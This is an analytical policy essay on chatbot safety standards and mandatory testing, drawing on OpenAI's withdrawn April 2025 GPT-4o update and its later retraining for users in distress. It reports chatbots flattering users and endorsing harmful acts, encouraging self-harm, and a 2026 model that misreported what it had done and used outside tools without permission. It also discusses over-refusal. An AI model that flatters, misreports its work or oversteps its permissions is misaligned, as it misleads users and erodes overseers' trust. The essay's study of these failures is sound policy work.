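# Holding AI developers to a high safety standard for chatbots, and the case for mandatory testing

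## Chatbot harms, safety standards and kinds of testing

A chatbot is a product that converses with the public in natural language. Companies sell some as assistants for work and study, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and others as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. Users pay little attention to the difference. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for state legislators, about half of American adults use chatbots and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. In a British survey of teenagers, the most popular "companion" was ChatGPT. It therefore makes more sense to define a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. California's legal definition takes this approach, so it can cover general assistants. The company that trains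 the underlying language model is the developer, and the company that offers the chatbot to users is the operator. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT.

Families and state governments accuse AI companies of releasing chatbots that hurt people when they could have released safer ones. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, say a chatbot guided him to the decision, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). Supporters of stricter rules believe that companies already know how to build safer chatbots, and that courts and regulators should judge them by what is achievable. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to impose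 a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and to make companies test for risks to minors and publish the results. Meyer's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (2026) lists mundane remedies such as product recalls, executive pay tied to safety outcomes, and the release of test results before a launch.

Opponents answer that chatbots help many people and that the tragedies are few. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. They also cite a survey of 12- to 21-year-olds in which 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and over 92% of those found it helpful. Techdirt (2026) calls the cases that went wrong "very real, very tragic, but still somewhat rare". On this view, strict rules would take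 a useful product away from people who have no other help.

Neither side's evidence is enough to establish how much harm chatbots cause overall. Lawsuits can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs, and users who say a chatbot helped them cannot know how they would have fared without it. JCOTS found little evidence of cause and effect across whole populations, because most studies are small and short and many other things affect mental health. Even a low rate of harm could affect many people. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million users show suicidal intent each week, a figure researchers at Stanford SPIRALS repeat. The chatbot did not necessarily cause their distress. But if it answered only one in a thousand of them dangerously, that would still be a thousand people a week, and whether a company should have prevented those replies depends on what it would have had to do to prevent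 them.

### The harms at issue

The gravest accusation against chatbots is that they encourage self-harm. JCOTS describes an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who had reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. Because the researchers chose people who had reported harm, the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they show that some real users received such replies.

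Reinforced delusion develops more gradually, as a user voices a false belief, the chatbot agrees, and the belief hardens over days of conversation. The usual cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests. Sycophancy also contributes to emotional dependence, as do design choices such as ending every reply with a question or answering a goodbye with "I'll miss you". Some users grieve when an update changes the chatbot's personality.

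The complaints also cover sexual conversations with minors and help with violence. According to Meyer, a man who shot nine people at Florida State University, killing two, exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before the attack, and the chatbot offered to recommend a gun or ammunition.

JCOTS attributes all these risks to the technology and design that chatbots share, whatever their makers call them. But when researchers simulated teenagers in crisis on 25 chatbots, general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. Such a wide gap between products of the same broad type suggests that a good part of the danger comes from design, as proponents of stricter rules maintain.

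### Ways to make a chatbot safer

Developers first try to make chatbots safe through training. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and steer the user towards help, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Trainers work from written rules for the model's behaviour. OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should balance helpfulness against harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the model should discuss violence as news or history but leave out operational detail. Training makes safe replies more likely but cannot guarantee that any single reply will be safe. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so a chatbot that first pointed to a suicide hotline might, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

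A second layer is classifiers, separate programs that monitor the conversation and block replies or alert staff. OpenAI found that its classifiers sometimes let dangerous content through because they rated it as less severe than it was. Engineers can lower the threshold, but then the classifier also blocks harmless replies. The result is over-refusal, where a chatbot declines or gives a scripted answer when a direct, helpful reply would have been safe.

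Memory can make a chatbot safer or less safe. Remembering everything about a user can deepen the user's attachment, which is an argument for limits, but without memory a chatbot cannot connect a question about medicines with the despair the user expressed the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and consults only when a serious risk arises. In the company's tests of many-conversation cases, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the chatbot still failed. It also reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes, which is evidence that improving safety need not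 make the product worse.

Operators can also limit how long people talk to chatbots. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. Character.AI planned a two-hour daily limit for teenagers as a step towards barring them from open-ended chat. J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said in *Making AI Chatbots Safer*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, that the company could have set such a limit from the beginning. *Companion chatbots* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, discusses a California bill that addresses "crisis interruption pauses".

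Setting limits for minors requires knowing which users are minors. OpenAI estimates age from how a person uses the product, and Google allows children under 13 only through a parent-managed account. Teenagers can get around many such checks, and stricter ones require collecting more personal data.

Finally, a chatbot can bring in another model or a person. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes sending sensitive conversations to a safer model. A chatbot can also direct the user to a crisis line or involve a parent, a contact the user has named, or, when someone seems about to attack others, a human reviewer who may call the police. Miers and Yeh warn that giving a hotline number at the first mention of distress can shame or frustrate people, especially those who already know about the hotline.

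JCOTS takes the companies' voluntary measures as a sign that safeguards are technically feasible. It also notes that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, still rated the chatbots with these measures "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". Outsiders have little information on how well the measures work.

### Four standards, one example

Suppose a company's own tests simulate long conversations with people in crisis, and the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 4 out of 100. Its engineers know that having a second model reread the whole conversation before each reply goes out would cut this to 1 in 100. The fix would cost 0.8% of the company's revenue and raise the share of ordinary conversations about grief that get a scripted answer from 2% to 5%. Two of the company's five main competitors use something similar. The company releases the chatbot without the fix, and a user comes to harm.

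Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Under it, a court would ask what a reasonable company in the same position would have done about a foreseeable harm. This company knew its failure rate, which counts against it. It can reply that most competitors did not use the fix and that it weighed the extra scripted answers in good faith. A jury could side with either party. The company's size may also matter. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) thinks courts are unlikely to expect as much of a small start-up as of a very large company.

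A claimant can instead allege a design defect and point to a safer design that was available. Good faith then helps the company much less, because the court compares the chatbot with the safer version. The fix costs little, so the company's best argument is that the safer version serves grieving users worse. It can also argue that the fix would not have prevented this injury.

The highest feasible standard is a duty to make a chatbot as safe as current technology allows, whatever competitors do. The company must install the fix, since it works and the company can afford it, and must keep looking for a better one. Over-refusal is harder to classify. If a scripted answer merely annoys people, the annoyance counts for little under a strict reading of the standard. But if it drives a desperate person away from the only help they would accept, it is a safety failure. A regulator has to count such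 failures alongside dangerous replies, because counting only dangerous replies would push companies towards chatbots that will not discuss sadness at all.

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful. It would remain exposed after installing the fix, because one simulated crisis in 100 still goes wrong. The claimant must still prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a suicide has several causes. Strict liability also does not require the company to install the fix. The company compares the price of the fix with the damages it expects to avoid. A bereaved family may sue, but a user turned away by a scripted reply almost never will, so those damages are lopsided. Miers and Yeh's prediction that liability will lead to blunt, scripted replies is most persuasive against this standard.

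### How other industries define a feasible level of safety

Lawmakers elsewhere have written duties close to the highest feasible standard, which differ mainly in how they treat cost. American workplace law has the strongest wording, requiring the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the cotton industry challenged a dust limit that would cost it an estimated $656.5 million, arguing that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The Court rejected this argument, holding that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that Congress had already placed workers' health above every consideration except those that make protection unachievable.

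Cost therefore matters only as an outer limit. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a 2016 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a rule may ruin marginal firms as long as it does not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. OSHA presumes that an industry can afford a rule that costs less than 1% of revenue and less than 10% of profits. The invented fix, at 0.8% of revenue, would meet the revenue limit.

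In practice the duty has been weaker than its wording. OSHA has to prove feasibility with evidence from site visits and industry surveys, and it can seldom prove that companies could do more than they commonly do already. It proposed a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre for hexavalent chromium, an industrial carcinogen, but settled on 5, although it expected 10 to 45 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years of exposure at that level. A chatbot regulator that depended on companies for data would probably have the same problem.

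British law lets employers weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit, but gives more weight to safety. Employers must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE also warns its inspectors that a high standard at a few employers does not bind the rest until HSE has recognised it as good practice. The company in the example would therefore not have to adopt the fix just because two competitors had, and in this respect the British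 duty falls short of the highest feasible standard.

Pollution law sets standards of varying strictness. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* distinguishes "best practicable" technology from "best available technology economically achievable". For the first, the agency considers total cost in relation to the pollution avoided and usually takes an average of the best performers. For the second, it looks to the best performance the industry can afford. New plants face stricter limits than old ones because they can install the best equipment from the start. European law on industrial emissions (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines "best" as most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, but counts a technique as "available" only if the industry can adopt it under viable economic and technical conditions, taking costs and advantages into account.

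The EPA requires each plant to meet a set result but lets it choose its own equipment. This approach would suit chatbots because their engineering changes every few months. But the agency can enforce a numerical limit only where it has an approved way to measure it, and there is no agreed method for chatbots yet.

### Kinds of test and who runs them

Pre-deployment testing measures a chatbot's behaviour before the public can use it. The simplest test sends a single message and checks the reply. Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology, and his colleague Stenqvist told Frances (2026, *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*) that this test misses the harm that matters most. A chatbot may respond well to the first mention of suicide but badly by the fiftieth exchange, or agree with a paranoid user without ever producing a banned phrase. Monperrus and Stenqvist are developing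 chatbot tests that they hope to offer to companies.

A multi-turn test runs a whole conversation between the chatbot and a simulated user, a language model playing a person such as a distressed teenager. Another language model, the model grader, can score the transcript against a written rubric. The scores are only as reliable as the rubric and the simulated user's portrayal of the person. Monperrus and Stenqvist propose checking whether clinicians agree with one another about a transcript and whether the automated score matches their judgment, but as of February 2026 they had not yet validated their own method with practitioners.

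Legislators who want testing must also decide who does it and what happens when a chatbot fails.

| Regime | Who tests | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The company, if it chooses | Whatever the company decides |
| Required self-assessment | The company, because the law requires it | The company must record or report the risk, and may have to reduce it; penalties for skipping the assessment |
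| Independent audit | An outside party checks that the company follows required practices | A adverse finding, on which a regulator or the public can act |
| Certification | A regulator or an approved body, before release | The company may not release the chatbot |
| Liability after harm | No one has to; experts examine the chatbot during a lawsuit | Damages, if the court finds the company responsible |

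Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that large AI companies have kept only half of the general voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The group proposes requiring companies to assess themselves, with lawsuits as a backstop. Self-assessment draws on the people who know the product best, but those people are judging their own work. Branch would have a regulator audit companies regularly. However, an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised even if the tests were bad.

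Of the five regimes, only certification keeps a failing chatbot off the market by default, so it depends most on a sound test. One objection to certification is that its cost and delay will stifle innovation. Nonnecke replies that safety rules did not destroy the car or toy industries. Liability can cover harms that no tester thought of, but only after someone has suffered them, and damages are worth little if the company cannot pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

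Lawmakers can combine these regimes, as California's Adam's Law does with risk assessments and audits. They can also add a safe harbour, which legally protects a company that meets a stated standard, and Congress can override state law with a federal rule (pre-emption). The combination matters because a regime that sounds strict can enforce a low standard. If a company could earn a certificate by passing a few single-message tests, and the certificate shielded it from lawsuits, injured users would be worse off than under ordinary negligence law.

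## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users. It praised them even when they said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, then explained how it had tested the model and why it had released it anyway. Families began suing over GPT-4o months later.

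### How the update reached users

In a brief first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and in a blog post of the same title compared it to the post-mortem that engineers write after an outage (Willison, 2025).

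The second account starts with how OpenAI updates a model. Trainers first show it examples of ideal replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

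For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also give a thumbs-up to replies that merely please them. OpenAI also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed.

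OpenAI then checked the model in four ways. Automated tests measured its mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked with the model in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how much they used it.

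The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had no release test for either. It released the update on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

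OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. This removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, some of whom had the update for about five days.

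In a design-defect claim, the safer alternative would be the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was running the week before the update. OpenAI also found a partial remedy in one weekend. It would therefore struggle to argue that it could not have made ChatGPT less flattering, though this does not prove that the update injured anyone.

### What a testing requirement would have caught

OpenAI's plainest failure was that it had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that the model was not following the company's goals. A law requiring companies to test for sycophancy, or to test models against all of their own published rules, could have caught the problem. A general duty to run safety tests would have changed nothing, because OpenAI was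 already running them.

After the rollback, Adler asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A test produces a score, but someone still has to decide how much flattery is too much. The easiest rule is that a new version must do no worse than the last one. That rule would probably have stopped the April update, which OpenAI described as noticeably more sycophantic, but it would also have accepted whatever level of flattery the earlier version had.

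A testing requirement would have done little about the testers' warning, because OpenAI did run the hands-on check and found a problem. The company then gave it less weight than the favourable numbers. To address this, a law would have to cover the decision as well as the test, for example by making the company record each objection and its reasons for going ahead. Even then, a tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is a weak basis for halting a release. Experienced testers probably have doubts about many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI knows only in hindsight that this doubt deserved more attention.

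The reward for user approval caused a subtler problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-ups in the A/B test as evidence that the model was good. This made a favourable result almost certain, and that result decided the launch. A sycophancy test would have detected the flattery whatever its cause, but OpenAI would still have had the same reason to train on approval next time, and to look for the most flattery that would pass the test.

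### Why flattery pays

There is much more evidence that users reward flattery than this one update. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 11,587 prompts to 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They measured the share of replies that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly took a side. On average, the models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did.

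The headline figure draws on three sets of prompts. In 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 points higher, if the paper's chart shows percentage points. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts in which the community had ruled against the writer, so the human rate was zero, while the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The remaining 6,560 prompts described potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

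One Reddit user asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o commended the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, that version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, months before the faulty update. Rolling back an update can undo a sudden increase in flattery but still leave a model that flatters users. The researchers ran all of these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates describe models that companies have since replaced.

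Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves on the wrong side of a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

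People who received support became more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. They also became less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. These judgments did not change with a warm or neutral tone, or when participants were told that the reply came from an AI. Labelling replies as AI-generated or making their tone cooler would therefore be a poor substitute for changing what the chatbot tells people.

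Participants still preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because the researchers found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. Some of the preference may therefore be dislike of a chatbot instructed to disapprove. The researchers also measured what people said they would do after one session, whereas a company cares about what they do over months. The results are good evidence that flattery attracts users, but much weaker evidence of how much money it earns.

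OpenAI withdrew the April update within days of users complaining, which suggests that public embarrassment can correct obvious flattery, such as a chatbot praising someone for stopping their medication. But when a chatbot mildly takes a user's side in a quarrel, the user is likely to think they have received good advice and not complain. Developers therefore face much less commercial pressure to correct this kind of flattery.

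Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and suggest that regulators require audits of chatbots' behaviour before release, using measures like theirs. Such audits would fill the gap in OpenAI's testing. Auditors would also have to count unwarranted disapproval, just as they would have to count over-refusal. Otherwise, a chatbot could score well by disapproving even of someone who wants to leave a violent partner.

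### The release OpenAI held back in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The *Journal*'s report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. OpenAI dropped the model even though it was better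 than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks unaided.

In early 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and the results seldom delayed a launch. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B tests looked good. It kept that promise on deception with GPT-6.1 Astra, though no law specifically required it to.

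A regulator could also use the comparison with the predecessor. If the earlier model was more honest about its own actions, that level of honesty was clearly achievable. A regulator enforcing the highest feasible standard could start from the best level a company has already reached, without first deciding how much deception is acceptable in general.

Still, OpenAI's commercial interests conflicted less with safety in 2026 than in 2025. Customers tend to like sycophancy, but a model that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions is a nuisance to paying customers. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a chatbot that users preferred to the old one but that was worse for them.

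### Learning from mistakes, and who gets to see them

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that OpenAI responded in 2025 faster than any legislature would have. Within about a week of completing the rollout, it had withdrawn the update, published two explanations and promised new sycophancy tests. It also promised a trial phase for volunteers and notes on known limitations, even for small updates. Later that year it retrained ChatGPT for conversations with people in distress.

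A badly written law could even have made things worse. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and a rule requiring a regulator to approve every change to a public chatbot would also have covered the emergency change to the system prompt. The flattering version might then have stayed up longer while OpenAI waited for approval. Any approval scheme would need an exception for urgent fixes.

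OpenAI learned from a mistake that the public had already noticed. It left the testers' unease out of its first account and disclosed it only in the second, after critics such as Willison had asked for more. If the flattery had been a little milder, OpenAI might not have withdrawn the update or published any account of it. A release looks the same from outside whether or not anyone objected to it, so outsiders cannot count the releases in which staff raised a concern and managers went ahead. It is also hard for them to check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to act on such concerns.

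Being candid can also hurt a company. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. The passages of their letter quoted in *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a chatbot bill, describe the danger in almost the same words as OpenAI's own post-mortem. A company that sees its explanation repeated in a letter from prosecutors may disclose less next time. A legal duty to disclose would at least apply equally to its more secretive competitors.

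The attorneys general asked the companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results before each release. They also asked them to let outside researchers test unreleased models and publish findings without company approval, and to keep revenue out of decisions about model safety. If OpenAI had published a list of its test results before the April 2025 update, the list would have shown that it had no sycophancy test, and someone could have asked why before the update went out. The testers' doubts would still have stayed private unless OpenAI also had to publish internal objections. Requiring that would be riskier, because staff may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to be published.

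## OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT for users in distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model, a version of GPT-5 retrained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published three weeks later, estimated that the new model broke the company's rules for such conversations 65 to 80% less often than the 15 August version. Such a large reduction in seven weeks appears to be strong evidence that safer chatbots are feasible, but OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the test cases and took most of the measurements itself.

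### How OpenAI defined and measured a good reply

The retraining covered conversations in which the user shows signs of psychosis or mania, talks about suicide or self-harm, or seems attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people, their own wellbeing or their obligations. OpenAI calls the last of these emotional reliance. For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, or taxonomy, describing what these conversations look like and which replies it does and does not want.

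More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the retraining by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. In one sample conversation OpenAI published, a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot answers that no outside force can do that, leads the user through a grounding exercise (naming five things they can see, breathing slowly) and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line.

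OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to score it. That is sensible engineering, but if a guide contains a mistake, the model learns the mistake and is scored as correct for repeating it.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways. A model graded replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area. Clinicians compared over 1,800 replies from the new and older models. The company also estimated how often replies to real users broke the guides.

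| Area | Rule-breaking replies in live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Undesired replies as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated score on hard cases, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | down 65% | down 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | down 65% | down 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | down about 80% | down 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated scores rose most in the areas where OpenAI had previously done the least work. It had trained its models to handle conversations about self-harm for years, but only now added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. This suggests that the August model did badly in these areas because OpenAI had neglected them, and that much of the improvement was easy to make.

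Part of the rise, however, comes from how OpenAI chose the cases. OpenAI built the new tests around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) The old model was bound to score poorly on a test made of these failures, and a different model would probably have scored better even without special training. A fairer comparison would use hard cases chosen without looking at how either model answered them.

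The clinicians' ratings are less open to this objection, and they show a smaller gain, although the comparison is with an older model, GPT-4o. Platformer took the ratings as a sign that OpenAI still had work to do. For example, if GPT-4o gave an undesired reply in 40% of the hard cases, the new model would still have done so in roughly 20% to 25% of them.

Clinicians also disagreed about what made a good reply, reaching the same verdict in 71 to 77% of cases. This is modest agreement, since two people would agree 50% of the time if each approved half the replies at random, and 68% of the time if each approved four in five. An automated score of 97% therefore reflects one reading of the guide, and a competent psychiatrist might well mark some of those replies differently.

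### Scores since October 2025

ChatGPT lost some of these gains in November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant. The new model scored 88% on mental health, down from 94% for the October model, and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 99%. It was still far better than the August model. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the August model 69% on emotional reliance, whereas the October addendum gave it 51%. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change. Without a fixed test, outsiders can compare models within one system card but not from one card to the next.

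By 2026 OpenAI was using a harder test. In the October version, the grader read a fixed conversation and judged only the chatbot's last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the newer version, in which a simulated user tries to draw out a bad answer and the grader checks every reply. The scores below show the share of the chatbot's messages that stayed within OpenAI's policies. They come from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an update that August.

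| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

On self-harm, the share of bad messages fell from 16% to 3% with the June update, then rose to 10% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but released the model anyway, saying that an experiment with real users had shown no increase in undesired replies. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

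That reason deserves some weight, because real conversations matter more than artificial ones. But OpenAI itself had warned in November that such experiments have wide error bars, because they are fairly small and bad replies are rare. Suppose an experiment covers a million users, of whom about 1,500 show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the old model answers 1% of them badly, 15 people get bad replies. An increase to 45 would stand out, but an increase to 20 could easily be chance. If the old model fails only one person in a thousand, OpenAI would expect to see one or two cases and could learn almost nothing. The system card gives neither the size of the experiment nor the number of bad replies.

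A rule that each model must be at least as safe as the last would have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol, or at least forced OpenAI to show its evidence. But users would have had to wait for a model that made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, including medical ones. OpenAI could also have tried to recover June's result on self-harm before the release. The highest feasible standard would have required it to explain why it could not.

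The August card was also the first to include tests for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81% on eating disorders, against 64% for the June model, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between them. That a 17-point gap may be due to chance suggests there were few test cases. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories. On the simulated-user tests, the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

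These percentages can't show whether ChatGPT is safer than its competitors, because OpenAI scores its models against its own policies. Anthropic or Google could get a higher number with a more lenient policy or easier test cases. A fair comparison gives each chatbot the same conversations, as researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London did in the test described in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

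### How many people a failure rate represents

OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show each kind of distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Santa Clara University.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People per week | If 5% get a bad reply | If 10% get a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 28,000 | 56,000 |
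| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

The rows should not be added together, because one person can show several signs. The 5% and 10% are assumptions, and OpenAI's test results should not be used in their place. The October model failed 9% of the hard cases on self-harm, but OpenAI picked those cases for their difficulty, and many were very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models. A typical user who mentions suicide is much easier to answer well. OpenAI also runs its standard tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT.

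The tests also count the wrong thing for this purpose. A reply fails if it does not fully comply with the guide, so some failures are clumsy rather than dangerous. However, the simulated-user scores are per message, and a person in crisis may receive dozens of messages. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies would have an 88% chance of containing at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that chance but make those conversations worse.

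The calculation requires the failure rate among ordinary users in distress. OpenAI reported that this rate fell by 65% for self-harm, but did not give the rate itself. The published figures are consistent with a fall from 10% to 3.5%, which would still leave about 42,000 people a week getting a bad reply, or with a fall from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave about 4,200.

The number of people in distress is also uncertain. OpenAI compares detecting them to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 560,000 users had signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would add about 800,000 false alarms. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. They show that the problem involves a great many people, but they are not precise enough to determine how many of them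 ChatGPT fails.

### Steven Adler's demand for proof

Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who criticised the company's testing of the April update, studied the transcript of one user's conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to about a million words. The user, Allan Brooks, had no history of mental illness but spent about three weeks in a delusion that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2025).

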